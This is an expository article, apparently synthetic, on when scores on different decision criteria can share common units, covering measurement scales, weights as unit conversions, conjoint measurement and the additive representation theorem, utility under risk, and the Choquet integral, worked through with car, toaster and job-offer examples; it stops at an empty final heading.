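# When scores on different criteria can be put into common units

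## What the scores mean and what a weight converts

People choosing between cars, jobs or sites for a power station usually care about several things. A car buyer may want a low price, comfort and safety, but the car that does best on one of these rarely does best on all of them. A common way to decide, called multi-criteria decision analysis, is to score each option on each criterion and then combine the scores into a single number. Combining them is the difficult step, because adding points of comfort to points of safety makes sense only if a point of comfort is worth some definite amount of safety.

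A criterion score is a number for how good an option is on one criterion. An absolute utility is a number for how good an option is overall, which ranks it against any other option and does not depend on which other options are present. Criteria are commensurable if their scores can all be expressed in one common unit. A weight is the factor that converts a criterion's units into that common unit before the scores are added.

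Suppose car A scores 2 for comfort and 9 for safety, written (2, 9), and car B scores (5, 4). The unweighted sums are 11 and 9, so A ranks higher. Whether that ranking means anything depends on what kind of numbers the scores are.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The standard vocabulary comes from the psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, without resolving its disagreement. Stevens thought the dispute was about the meaning of "measurement". He defined measurement as any assignment of numerals to things according to a rule, and he classified scales by how their numbers can be changed while the scale still serves its purpose.

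The numbers on an ordinal scale can be replaced with any others that keep the same order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. If a geologist replaced the hardness numbers 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 10 and 500, the new numbers would carry the same information, so the gaps between them mean nothing.

An interval scale permits less. One may only multiply every number by the same positive constant and add another constant. Temperature in everyday units works this way, so readings of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 86 in Fahrenheit. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10, since 68 is not twice 50. But the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30 on both thermometers, so ratios of differences are meaningful. A ratio scale has a fixed zero and permits only multiplication, as in converting feet to inches. If one plank is twice as long as another, it is twice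 as long in any unit of length. Stevens points out that calendar dates form an interval scale while periods of time form a ratio scale, so the same subject matter can involve both.

As Narens (1981) observes, anyone who assumes a type of scale for a variable makes empirical assumptions about it. A buyer who adds comfort scores assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 8 to 9, and a survey in which people only rank cars by comfort doesn't support that assumption. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) treats overall scores as an interval scale, so an analyst may conclude that one option lies much closer to a second than to a third, but not that it has twice the benefit of either.

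### From criterion scores to an absolute utility

A compact statement of how the scores combine appears in Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, a paper by an engineer on preferences in economics, law and ecology. Klimenko calls criterion scores "fractional utilities" and reads them as degrees of satisfaction with respect to one criterion. He defines the absolute utility of an option A as

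r(A) = (1/W) Σ wₖ rₖ(A)

where rₖ(A) is A's score on criterion k, wₖ is the weight of that criterion, the sum runs over all the criteria, and W is the total of the weights. Dividing by W turns the sum into an average. It affects every option in the same proportion and so cannot change their order. The weights have one job in this formula, which is to rescale units.

Klimenko then states the proposition that if the fractional utilities are commensurable, an absolute utility can express the overall preference, and the preference is therefore transitive. Transitivity means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The proposition holds because each option receives a single number, and if one number exceeds a second and the second exceeds a third, the first exceeds the third. Klimenko adds that combining the scores non-linearly would not change the conclusion, which is right,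 since any rule that gives each option one fixed number has the same effect. His main interest is in the preference cycles that can appear when scores share no unit or when people compare them imprecisely.

All the difficulty is therefore in the premise. Klimenko assumes, without deriving it, that people can compare their degrees of satisfaction on different criteria. He calls this "reasonable to expect" and moves from there to common units of satisfaction. The assumption has some appeal, because most car buyers would give up a little comfort for a lot of safety. But the formula requires a single rate of exchange over the whole range of the scores, and a willingness to make one such exchange does not show that a single rate exists.

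A transitive preference also doesn't show that the premise was true. A buyer who ranks cars by safety and uses comfort only to break ties has transitive preferences. But if safety scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no finite weight on safety reproduces this ranking, because a gain in comfort would outweigh a small enough loss of safety in the weighted sum.

### What changes when the units change

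Suppose somebody now records comfort in units ten times smaller. Car A's comfort score goes from 2 to 20 and car B's from 5 to 50. The cars and the buyer's feelings about them haven't changed, but the sums are now 20 + 9 = 29 for A and 50 + 4 = 54 for B, so B ranks first. A weight of 0.1 on comfort restores the original order, since 0.1 × 20 + 9 = 11 and 0.1 × 50 + 4 = 9.

Adjusting the weight can compensate for any change that an interval scale permits. If an analyst replaces each comfort score x with ax + b, the weight on comfort must change from w to w/a. The contribution of comfort is then (w/a)(ax + b) = wx + wb/a, and the extra term wb/a is the same for every car, so it drops out of any comparison. A change that preserves only the order of the scores, such as squaring them or taking their logarithms, alters the relative sizes of the gaps between them, and no single weight can correct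 that for every pair of cars.

Only the recording changed here. If the seats in both cars had actually become ten times as comfortable, the table of numbers would look the same, but the buyer would have a reason to reconsider, and a compensating weight of 0.1 would cancel a real improvement. Nebel draws this distinction for well-being, between real changes in how well off people are and changes in the unit of measurement alone.

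In the example, a weight of 1 and a weight of 0.1 express the same concern for comfort, because a weight has no meaning apart from the units it converts. *UTA-poly and UTA-splines* (2016) removes the weights altogether by multiplying each criterion's scores by its weight. Scores that ran from 0 to 1 with a weight of 0.3 now run from 0 to 0.3 with no weight, and the ranking of the options stays the same. For this reason, specialists often prefer the term "scaling constant". In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), the scaling constants calibrate the value functions of the different attributes, which would otherwise be separate.

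The conversion is easy to see when one criterion is money. Models of how travellers choose routes attach a coefficient to each criterion, such as cost or travel time. If the modeller sets the cost coefficient to one, every other coefficient becomes a willingness to pay, as *Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets* (2018) explains.

A household example in a UK government manual, *Multi-criteria analysis*, can be read the same way. A family compares toasters priced from £18 to £30, scores every criterion from 0 for the worst toaster on the list to 100 for the best, and divides 100 points of weight among the criteria. The £12 price difference gets 30 points, the difference between the two best ratings for even toasting gets 15, and an adjustable slot gets 25. The family values each pound between £18 and £30 equally, so these weights imply that the better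 evenness rating is worth £6 to them and the adjustable slot £10.

The father says he cares most about even toasting and is still uneasy about its low weight. His daughter has the better argument. Every toaster on the shortlist already toasts more evenly than average, so the weight of 15 applies to the small difference that remains, not to evenness in general. If the most expensive toaster had cost £42, the price range would have been £24 instead of £12, and the family would have had to double the weight on price relative to the others to express the same preferences. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* states the general rule that, when scores run from the worst available outcome to the best, a wider range of outcomes calls for a larger weight, other things being equal.

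"How important is this criterion?" is therefore an incomplete question. The Government Analysis Function rejects weights that stakeholders base on a criterion's name. Its example is safety, which almost everyone considers very important and will weight heavily even when the options hardly differ in safety. The statement "safety matters more than upholstery" is probably clear and true, but only because listeners supply the ranges themselves, imagining a fatal crash on one side and a worn seat on the other. A complete question specifies the amounts being compared. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much one must gain on one objective to make up for achieving less on another. A weight expresses that rate in the units of the scores.

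### Comparing gains and comparing levels

Scores on different criteria can be comparable in more than one way. Unit comparability means that a person can compare gains and losses across criteria. The buyer can judge, for example, that going from 4 to 9 in safety is worth more than going from 2 to 5 in comfort. Level comparability means that a person can say an option scores higher on one criterion than on another, for example that car A is safer than it is comfortable, without being able to compare the sizes of gains.

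Comparing levels on different criteria can be strange. *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* (2008) gives the example of asking a driver whether fuel consumption of 5 litres per 100 kilometres is preferable to a top speed of 200 kilometres per hour. Most drivers would not know how to answer. The paper proposes matching only two reference points across the criteria, a bad level and a good level on each. Two points fix the zero and the unit of an interval scale, and so determine the position of every other level.

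How comparable the scores must be depends on the rule for combining them. The table applies two rules to cars A and B. One adds each car's scores, and the other judges each car by its lower score, as a buyer who wants no serious weakness might.

| Change to the recorded scores | A | B | Higher sum | Better lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 9) | (5, 4) | A, 11 to 9 | B, 4 to 2 |
| Add 3 to every comfort score | (5, 9) | (8, 4) | A, 14 to 12 | A, 5 to 4 |
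| Multiply every comfort score by 10 | (20, 9) | (50, 4) | B, 54 to 29 | A, 9 to 4 |
| Take the base-10 logarithm of every score | (0.30, 0.95) | (0.70, 0.60) | B, 1.30 to 1.26 | B, 0.60 to 0.30 |

Adding 3 to the comfort scores moves the zero of that scale. The sum still favours A by 2 points, but the lower-score rule switches from B to A. Taking logarithms of all four scores keeps their order, so the lower-score rule still picks B, but the sum now favours B too. A sum therefore needs comparable units but not comparable levels, and the reverse is true of the lower-score rule. Multiplying the scores on only one criterion disrupts the comparability of both units and levels.

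Klimenko calls scores "incommensurable" when a person can compare improvements across criteria but not levels. The term is confusing, since such scores do share a unit and one can add them after weighting. For such scores, he replaces utilities with pairwise measures of how much better one option is than another. If such a measure is just the difference between two scores, their zero points cancel and an absolute utility exists after all. His replacement is needed only when the strength of a preference is not a difference of scores, which he thinks is common.

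There is some reason to agree with him. In a standard additive model of route choice, only differences between scores matter, so travellers should split between routes with scores of 1 and 6 (minutes of travel, say) just as they split between routes with scores of 100 and 105. *Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets* rejects this as a description of how real travellers would behave. Five minutes seem to matter less on a long journey. A modeller could still add the scores by putting time on a curved scale, but the criterion scores would then no longer be the minutes.

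### The same problem between people

If Ann and Ben take the place of comfort and safety, the arithmetic stays as it was. Policy A gives Ann a utility of 2 and Ben a utility of 9, policy B gives them 5 and 4, and the total favours A only if Ann's unit matches Ben's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sorts the possibilities by the same method that Stevens used, asking which rescalings preserve all the information in a set of utilities:

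- If each person's numbers may undergo their own multiplication and their own shift, no comparison between people has meaning.
- If everyone's numbers undergo the same multiplication but may shift separately, gains and losses become comparable.
- If everyone's numbers undergo the same order-preserving change, whatever it is, levels become comparable.
- If everyone shares both the multiplication and the shift, both kinds of comparison have meaning.

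Multiplying everybody's utility by ten then only changes the unit, like switching between centimetres and inches. If we multiply only Ann's, adding the utilities is like adding her height in inches to Ben's in centimetres.

People make such comparisons every day. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, imagines a cook who switches from Marmite pâté to chocolate crêpes because one guest finds Marmite revolting and the other, a connoisseur, will lose only a little. Economists have traditionally denied that evidence could support such a judgement. List quotes Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1932 that there is "no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people". Comparing people does look harder than comparing criteria in one respect, because nobody experiences both Ann's satisfaction and Ben's. A single buyer enjoys both the comfort and the safety,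 and reveals something about the rate of exchange by choosing.

### Whether a unit exists, is unique, and is measurable

Disputes about common units often confuse three separate questions. One is whether a common unit exists, meaning whether any set of scores and weights reproduces a person's preferences as a sum. Mathematical theorems can answer this. *UTA-poly and UTA-splines* and *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024) both rely on theorems showing that an additive form exists if the preferences meet certain conditions. The best known condition is preferential independence, which requires that preferences over some criteria stay the same when the fixed values of the others change.

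More than one weight may fit a buyer's preferences. Suppose a buyer will only ever face cars A and B, and prefers A. With a weight of w on comfort and 1 on safety, A scores 2w + 9 and B scores 5w + 4, so A scores higher for every w below 5/3. All these weights fit equally well, and no further fact about the buyer's preferences between the two cars would decide among them. Preferences over more cars can narrow the range. If the buyer also finds A exactly as good as a third car with scores of (5, 6), then 2w + 9 must equal 5w + 6, so w must be 1. Theorems on uniqueness, which Narens and Luce (1986) survey alongside those on existence, specify how much the weights can vary and still fit the preferences.

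One can settle both of these questions without knowing how to measure anything. Critics of the mathematical theory of measurement complain that it describes scientists' actual procedures badly. Baccelli (2018) replies in *Beyond the Metrological Viewpoint* that the complaint is partly irrelevant, because the theory can investigate measurement without supplying a procedure. A theorem may establish that a buyer with complete and consistent preferences has exactly one rate of exchange between comfort and safety, even if no actual buyer could report it reliably. The opposite failure is at least as likely in practice. A form that requires people to divide 100 points among the criteria will always produce weights, even for people whose preferences no weighted sum can represent.

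List separates the questions in a similar way for the utilities of different people. He agrees with the economists that the observable evidence fits rival schemes for comparing Ann with Ben, but denies that this makes comparison impossible. He compares the problem to translation. On the philosopher W. V. Quine's account, several incompatible translation manuals can fit everything speakers do, yet long-standing convention determines which one people use, and they translate successfully. List argues that people can likewise settle on a scheme for comparing utilities by giving moral significance to certain states of affairs, or by tying utility to an observable sign of it. If he is right, the lack of decisive evidence does not rule out a shared unit for different people's utilities. But the size of the unit then depends partly on the convention, and two observers who agree on all the evidence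 could still rank policies A and B differently.

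## Theorems that derive a common scale from one person's trade-offs

When one person trades two criteria against each other, that person's choices may fix the rate of exchange, so nobody has to set it by convention. In the 1960s economists and psychologists worked out how regular the choices must be to fix a rate. Their method, conjoint measurement, also answered an old objection to measuring anything in psychology.

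The objection came from N. R. Campbell, a physicist turned philosopher. According to *Representational Measurement Theory*, he argued that measurement needs a form of quantification that experiments can confirm or reject. The only known form, he said, depends on physically combining objects, and psychology has no such operation of its own. For example, one can measure a table by laying copies of a standard rod end to end and counting how many match its length, but there is no obvious way to combine two satisfactions like this.

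Combining the goods themselves does not provide a common scale. In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot describe someone who would rather have only three pairs of trousers than only three jackets, but who also prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. Both preferences are sensible, but if values added up as the goods do, adding three pairs of trousers to each side of the first comparison could not reverse the preference.

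Conjoint measurement avoids the difficulty by measuring gaps between levels. It takes a gap on one criterion as the unit and uses the person's choices to find which gaps on another criterion match it.

### A standard sequence for salary and holiday

Suppose a woman comparing job offers cares about salary and days of annual holiday. An analyst picks a reference job that pays £30,000 with 20 days of holiday, and uses the increase from 20 to 25 days as the unit of measurement.

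The analyst asks which salary, with 20 days of holiday, would be exactly as good as £30,000 with 25 days. She answers £33,000. If her values for salary and holiday, v₁ and v₂, add up, then

v₁(£30,000) + v₂(25) = v₁(£33,000) + v₂(20),

so the rise from £30,000 to £33,000 is worth as much to her as the five extra days. The analyst now starts from £33,000 and repeats the question with the same five days. She answers £36,500. A third round, starting from £36,500, gives £40,500. These salaries form a standard sequence, a series of levels that are equally far apart in value.

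The analyst can then use the salary step from £30,000 to £33,000 as a unit for measuring holidays. She says that £33,000 with 25 days of holiday is as good as £30,000 with 31 days, and that £33,000 with 31 days is as good as £30,000 with 38 days. If the analyst sets the reference levels to 0 and the first step to 1, the scores are as follows.

| Value | Salary | Holiday |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £30,000 | 20 days |
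| 1 | £33,000 | 25 days |
| 2 | £36,500 | 31 days |
| 3 | £40,500 | 38 days |

The salary steps are £3,000, £3,500 and £4,000, so a pound is worth less to her as her pay rises. An analyst can find values between these marks by repeating the process with a shorter rod.

The table also predicts choices she has not yet made. A job with £40,500 and 20 days totals 3, and one with £36,500 and 31 days totals 4, so she should prefer the second. £36,500 with 25 days and £33,000 with 31 days both total 3, so the table predicts that she will find those two jobs equally good. Her answers don't imply this, even together with transitivity and preferential independence. If she prefers one of the two, no sum represents her preferences.

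### The additive representation theorem

A theorem states exactly what her preferences must be like for the sums to work. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* credits additive conjoint measurement to the economist Gerard Debreu in 1960 and to Luce and Tukey in 1964. In the notation of the theorem, x ≿ y means that x is at least as good as y, x ≻ y that x is better, and x ~ y that they are exactly as good as each other. An option with level x₁ on one criterion and x₂ on the other is (x₁, x₂). For two criteria there are five main conditions:

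- Ordering: she can compare any two options, so x ≿ y or y ≿ x, and her preferences are transitive, so x ≿ y and y ≿ z imply x ≿ z.
- Preferential independence: if (x₁, z₂) ≿ (y₁, z₂) for one level z₂, then (x₁, w₂) ≿ (y₁, w₂) for every level w₂, and likewise with the criteria exchanged. If she prefers the higher salary when holidays are short, she also prefers it when they are long.
- The Thomsen condition: if (x₁, x₂) ~ (y₁, y₂) and (y₁, z₂) ~ (z₁, x₂), then (x₁, z₂) ~ (z₁, y₂). Two exact matches that share a level on each criterion imply a third.
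- Restricted solvability: if (a₁, z₂) ≿ x ≿ (b₁, z₂), then some level c₁ gives (c₁, z₂) ~ x, and likewise for the other criterion. If one salary makes a job better than x and another makes it worse, some salary makes it an exact match.
- The Archimedean condition: if (aᵏ⁺¹, p₂) ~ (aᵏ, q₂) for every k, where p₂ and q₂ differ in value, and if b₁ ≻ aᵏ ≻ c₁ for every k, then the sequence of levels aᵏ is finite. No salary is so high that equal steps never reach it.

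As Bouyssou and Pirlot state the theorem, suppose that restricted solvability holds and that each criterion makes a difference to at least some choices. Then the other four conditions are necessary and sufficient for functions v₁ and v₂ to exist such that

(x₁, x₂) ≿ (y₁, y₂) exactly when v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) ≥ v₁(y₁) + v₂(y₂).

The Thomsen condition covers the insecure prediction about the two jobs. The job-seeker has said, in effect, that £36,500 with 20 days matches £30,000 with 31 days, and that £30,000 with 25 days matches £33,000 with 20 days. The condition then requires £36,500 with 25 days to match £33,000 with 31 days. Any additive representation needs this, because if we write the two known matches as equations between sums and add them, v₁(£30,000) and v₂(20) cancel, leaving the required match.

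If we plot v₁ on one axis and v₂ on the other, the lines joining jobs with equal salaries, jobs with equal holidays and jobs that are equally good form three families of parallel straight lines. Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) relied on a result about three such families, which G. Thomsen had proved earlier under stronger assumptions.

With three or more criteria that matter, the Thomsen condition is no longer needed as a separate assumption, because preferential independence then also applies to pairs of criteria, which makes it much stronger. Suppose the job-seeker also cares about her commute, and that replacing a long commute with a short one is worth exactly one step of salary or one step of holiday. She starts with £36,500, 25 days and the long commute. Exchanging the holiday step for the commute step gives an equally good job with £36,500, 20 days and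 the short commute. Her known trade-off between salary and holiday makes this as good as £30,000, 31 days and the short commute. Exchanging the commute step for a salary step then gives £33,000, 31 days and the long commute. This job is as good as the first, which is the match that the Thomsen condition had to guarantee. It now follows from preferential independence because each exchange leaves the third criterion unchanged.

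Restricted solvability excludes some preferences that satisfy both ordering and preferential independence. One example is a car buyer who ranks cars by safety and uses comfort only to break ties. This buyer ranks a car that scores 6 for safety and 3 for comfort below a car that scores 7 for safety and 5 for comfort, but above a car that scores 5 for both. Restricted solvability then requires some safety score at which a car with a comfort score of 5 is exactly as good as the first car. No such score exists, because the buyer prefers the more comfortable car if its safety score is 6 or higher, and the first car if it is lower.

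Restricted solvability does not require that every loss can be made up for by a gain on another criterion. In an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot, a firm can invest in software or in the cocaine trade, and cares about profit and its public image. If no profit would make the cocaine trade more attractive than software, the condition does not require that there be a profit at which the two are equally attractive.

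Debreu's version of the theorem assumes continuity, while the later algebraic version assumes solvability and the Archimedean condition. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, completed the argument that the algebraic version is more general. Whenever Debreu's continuity assumptions hold, the algebraic conditions also hold, and Wakker showed that the resulting value functions are then continuous.

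### Why the unit is shared and the zero is not

The theorem also has a uniqueness clause. If v₁ and v₂ represent someone's preferences as a sum, then so do v₁′ and v₂′ exactly when

v₁′ = αv₁ + β₁ and v₂′ = αv₂ + β₂,

where α is positive and is the same in both equations. With more criteria, each has its own βᵢ and all share the one α.

In the job-seeker's table, the analyst chose £30,000 and 20 days as zeros without comparing them, so each scale can shift separately. But the analyst chose only one unit, by giving the step from 20 to 25 days the value 1. The job-seeker's answers then determined how large a salary step had to be to count as 1. If the analyst doubled the salary values alone, £36,500 with 20 days would total 4 and £33,000 with 25 days would total 3, although the job-seeker finds those jobs equally good.

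This is what it means for one person's units to be commensurable. Klimenko assumed that people can compare degrees of satisfaction across criteria. Here the comparison of gains follows from the pattern of choices, so nobody has to report a degree of satisfaction. Levels remain incomparable. £33,000 and 25 days both have the value 1, but it doesn't follow that £33,000 is as good for a salary as 25 days is for a holiday, because the values depend on the reference job. If that job had offered 25 days, the analyst would have given 25 days the value 0.

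Uniqueness depends on a rich supply of levels, because without them the exact matches may not exist. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example with three levels on one criterion and two on the other. The ranking of all six combinations fits a sum equally well whether the middle level lies one third or two thirds of the way from the worst to the best. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* covers finite cases where the ranking does fix the values up to a shared α and separate shifts, but an analyst with a short list of real options can't count on having one.

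### Trade-off weights, swing weights and the range rule

The sum v₁ + v₂ has no weights because the standard sequence has already put both criteria into the same unit. If an analyst normalises the scores, the sum needs weights again. In Smith and Dyer's *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (2021), each criterion's score runs from 0 for its worst level to 1 for its best, and the overall value is Σ λᵢvᵢ(xᵢ), where the weights λᵢ add up to 1.

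Suppose the job-seeker's offers range from £30,000 to £40,500 and from 20 to 31 days. The salary range covers 3 of her units and the holiday range covers 2. If u₁ and u₂ are the normalised scores, then v₁ = 3u₁ and v₂ = 2u₂, so her total is 3u₁ + 2u₂. Dividing by 5 gives 0.6u₁ + 0.4u₂. In general, if Δᵢ is the value of going from the worst to the best level on criterion i, then

λᵢ = Δᵢ / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ).

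An analyst can find these weights without building the whole table by using trade-off weighting, which matches two options that differ on two criteria so that they are equally good. For example, the analyst asks her which salary with 20 days would be as good as £30,000 with 31 days. She answers £36,500, which is two thirds of the way up the salary scale in value. So λ₂ = ⅔λ₁, and since the weights add up to 1, λ₁ = 0.6 and λ₂ = 0.4.

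Swing weighting starts from an imaginary job with the worst level on every criterion, a salary of £30,000 and 20 days of holiday. The analyst asks her which criterion she would most like to raise to its best level, gives that swing 100 points, and asks how many points the other swing should get. She should choose salary and give holiday about 67 points, which leads to the same weights. *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* extends Macbeth, an assessment method that in effect uses swing weights. Macbeth sets each criterion's weight in proportion to the gain in satisfaction from replacing an option that is unacceptable on every criterion with one that is perfectly satisfactory on that criterion alone.

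The formula for λᵢ explains why a wider range needs a larger weight. Suppose another employer offers 38 days of holiday. The holiday range now covers 3 units instead of 2, and both weights become 0.5. The step from 20 to 25 days is now worth a third of the range instead of half, so each point of the normalised holiday score has to count for more, even though she cares no more about holidays than before.

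If the analyst keeps the old weights, the ranking goes wrong. The job-seeker finds £36,500 with 20 days exactly as good as £33,000 with 25 days. On the new scale, the old weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the first job 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.40 and the second 0.6 × ⅓ + 0.4 × ⅓ = 0.33. Weights of 0.5 each give both jobs 0.33. The weight on days must reflect the value of the range of days, which need not grow in proportion to the range itself. Here the range grew by 64 per cent, from 11 to 18 days, but its value grew by only 50 per cent. Experiments are needed to find out whether people adjust their stated weights in this way.

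### Equal steps may not feel equal

In swing weighting, a person is asked how much bigger one improvement is than another. The additive theorem does not use this judgement, because its conditions concern only which options a person would choose. The question is about strength of preference, and some theorists doubt that it has a clear meaning. Smith and Dyer cite the economist Mark Machina, who wrote that he would reply to such a question by asking what it meant.

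Their main example shows that the two kinds of judgement can give different numbers. A person values a life at q × √l × u(c), where q is quality of health, l is the number of years lived and u(c) depends on yearly consumption. Health ranges from 0.2 to 1, and length of life goes up to 50 years. If asked for the level of health half-way between 0.2 and 1, this person will naturally answer 0.6, because the value of a life rises in proportion to q. Trade-offs give a different half-way point, 0.447. The person would give up 40 of 50 years either to raise health from 0.2 to 0.447 or to raise it from 0.447 to 1. The two improvements are therefore equal steps in a standard sequence, even though the person judges the second to be more than twice as large.

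Neither answer is mistaken. Multiplying the three factors ranks lives in the same order as adding ln q, ½ ln l and ln u(c), so the person's preferences have an additive form, in which equal steps on the health scale are equal ratios of health. But if we drew curves for years and consumption like the one that gave 0.6 and added all three, the sum could rank lives wrongly.

An analyst can use the intuitive half-way points in a sum only if difference independence also holds, meaning that an improvement on one criterion is equally large whatever the levels of the others. This condition fails here because better health is worth more in a longer life. Smith and Dyer think that practitioners routinely assume difference independence without noticing. They cite Parnell and colleagues (1998), who scored 43 concepts for future US air and space systems on 134 attributes. The project teams agreed on the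 shape of each value curve before assessing points on it. Those shapes mean little unless difference independence holds, because curves with different shapes could represent the same preferences equally accurately.

Smith initially hoped that willingness to pay would give a more concrete common scale, but the amounts a person would pay can be added across criteria only if they stay the same at every salary. In the paper's example, a doctor finds a job in Los Angeles at $100,000 as good as one in Ann Arbor at $120,000, with salaries adjusted for living costs, so the better location is worth $20,000 to her. The job-seeker's preferences in the earlier example do supply a common unit, but it isn't the pound, because the five days between 20 and 25 are worth £3,000 to her when she earns £30,000 and £4,000 when she earns £36,500.

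Klimenko wanted the common unit to measure satisfaction. A standard sequence guarantees a unit that predicts choices between options, but that unit may not track how satisfied anyone feels, so the theorem may support him only in part.

### Choices under risk

Gambles provide another way to fix a unit. Suppose a second job-seeker ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let u₁ and u₂ be his utilities for salary and holiday, each running from 0 for the worst level on offer to 1 for the best. If his preferences between gambles on salary do not depend on the fixed level of holiday, and the same is true the other way round, then a standard result in decision analysis gives his overall utility as

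u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

The constant k₁ is the utility of a job with the best salary and the worst holiday. To find it, the analyst offers him a choice between that job for certain and a gamble with probability p of the best job on both criteria and otherwise the worst on both. If he is indifferent when p is 0.4, then k₁ = 0.4. Suppose the same procedure for holiday gives k₂ = 0.3. The product term then has a coefficient of 0.3, and

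u = 0.4u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.3u₁u₂.

Going from the worst to the best salary adds 0.4 to his utility when the holiday is at its worst and 0.7 when the holiday is at its best, so no single weight on u₁ can describe his preferences. Perhaps money is worth more to him when he has time to spend it.

The interaction affects which gambles he prefers. The first gamble gives him an even chance of the best job on both criteria or the worst on both, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The second gives him an even chance of the best salary with the worst holiday or the worst salary with the best holiday, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. Both gambles give him an even chance of the best salary and an even chance of the best holiday, but he prefers the first, where he gets both or neither. If k₁ and k₂ added up to 1, the product term would vanish, both gambles would have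 an expected utility of 0.5 and his utility would be a weighted sum. If they added up to more than 1, the criteria would partly substitute for each other and he would prefer the second gamble, which guarantees him the best level on one criterion.

He can still have an additive value function for jobs that he is certain to get. Multiplying his utility by 2.5 and adding 1 gives

1 + 2.5u = (1 + u₁)(1 + 0.75u₂),

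and taking logarithms turns the product into the sum ln(1 + u₁) + ln(1 + 0.75u₂). This sum ranks certain jobs exactly as u does. But its average is the same for both gambles, and he is not indifferent between them. His preferences therefore supply a common unit for choosing between certain jobs, and that unit fails as soon as he has to choose between risks.

### Interacting criteria and the Choquet integral

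Even this treatment cannot handle some interactions between criteria. Angilella, Corrente and Greco (2018) discuss a sports car buyer in *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model*. Maximum speed and acceleration are partly redundant, since fast cars usually accelerate well, so together they should count for less than the sum of their separate weights. Speed and a low price reinforce each other, because fast cars are rarely cheap.

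The Choquet integral is a rule that allows for such effects by giving a number to every set of criteria as well as to each one. For two criteria with scores f₁ and f₂, it can take the form

C = ν₁f₁ + ν₂f₂ + (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) min(f₁, f₂),

where ν₁ and ν₂ lie between 0 and 1. If both are 0, only the lower score counts. If both are 1, the formula gives the higher score, and if they add up to 1 it is an ordinary weighted sum. It looks much like the formula for risky choices, with a minimum in place of the product. The replacement matters, because one can multiply two scores without knowing which is higher, and one cannot take their minimum.

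For example, car A scores 2 for comfort and 9 for safety, while car B scores 5 and 4. If ν₁ and ν₂ are both 0.2, A's overall score is 0.4 + 1.8 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.4 and B's is 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.2, so B ranks first. Adding 3 to both cars' comfort scores raises A's overall score to 5.8 and B's to 4.8, which reverses the order. For this reason, *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* requires any change of scale to use the same multiplication and the same shift on every criterion.

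Comparing levels on different criteria is as awkward here as it was for fuel consumption and top speed, and many applications just assume a common scale. Timonin (2018), in *Choquet integral in decision analysis*, criticises Li and colleagues (2012) for doing this in their analysis of hotel reviews. Reviewers had rated location, price and other criteria from one to five stars, and Li and colleagues treated a star as the same amount of satisfaction on every criterion. Timonin finds this not completely unreasonable but sees no real evidence for it. Four stars for location might only mean that the hotel is better located than most.

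An earlier theorem suggests that such an assumption may be unnecessary. Timonin (2015), in *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets*, starts only from a person's preferences between options and does not assume that levels on different criteria are comparable. If the preferences satisfy his axioms, a Choquet integral represents them. If ν₁ and ν₂ both lie strictly between 0 and 1 and do not add up to 1, the only permitted changes to the scores are f₁′ = αf₁ + β and f₂′ = αf₂ + β. The two scores now share the shift β as well as α, so the preferences determine which level of comfort matches which level of safety.

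The cars show how choices can reveal this. When comfort is the lower score, the formula with both constants at 0.2 gives comfort a weight of 0.8 and safety a weight of 0.2. The buyer would give up four points of safety for one point of comfort, and finds (2, 9) exactly as good as (3, 5). When safety is the lower score, the weights are reversed, so the buyer needs four points of comfort to make up for one point of safety, and finds (5, 4) exactly as good as (9, 3). The rate of exchange changes abruptly where the two scores are equal. An observer who knew nothing about the scores could find the matching levels by looking for that change.

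If ν₁ and ν₂ add up to 1, the weights are the same on both sides and there is no break, so an additive representation gives common units but not matching levels. At the other extreme, the choices of a buyer who looks only at the lower score show which levels match but nothing about the sizes of gains.

The break also explains why no rescaling turns these preferences into a sum. They satisfy preferential independence, because more comfort or more safety is always better, but they violate the Thomsen condition. The formula makes (10, 0) as good as (2, 2), and (2, 4) as good as (12, 0), so the condition requires (10, 4) to be as good as (12, 2). The formula instead gives them scores of 5.2 and 4.

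Timonin admits that the meaning of a revealed match between levels is "not easy to grasp". In his best illustration, a project manager judges workers on quite different tasks, and the project's milestones correspond to a personal milestone for each worker. The manager's preferences would reveal this correspondence even if nobody had written it down. Timonin suggests that a planner's preferences over what two people receive could be read the same way. The match also depends on the Choquet form being right, since someone's rate of exchange might change abruptly for reasons unrelated to equal satisfaction.

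Angilella and colleagues note that a buyer's limited set of stated preferences is generally compatible with many common scales, so they sample the compatible scales and count how often each option takes each rank. Timonin adds that even unlimited data won't identify the weights if the criteria don't interact enough, because rescaling the scores can then offset a change in the weights.

### What the theorems leave open

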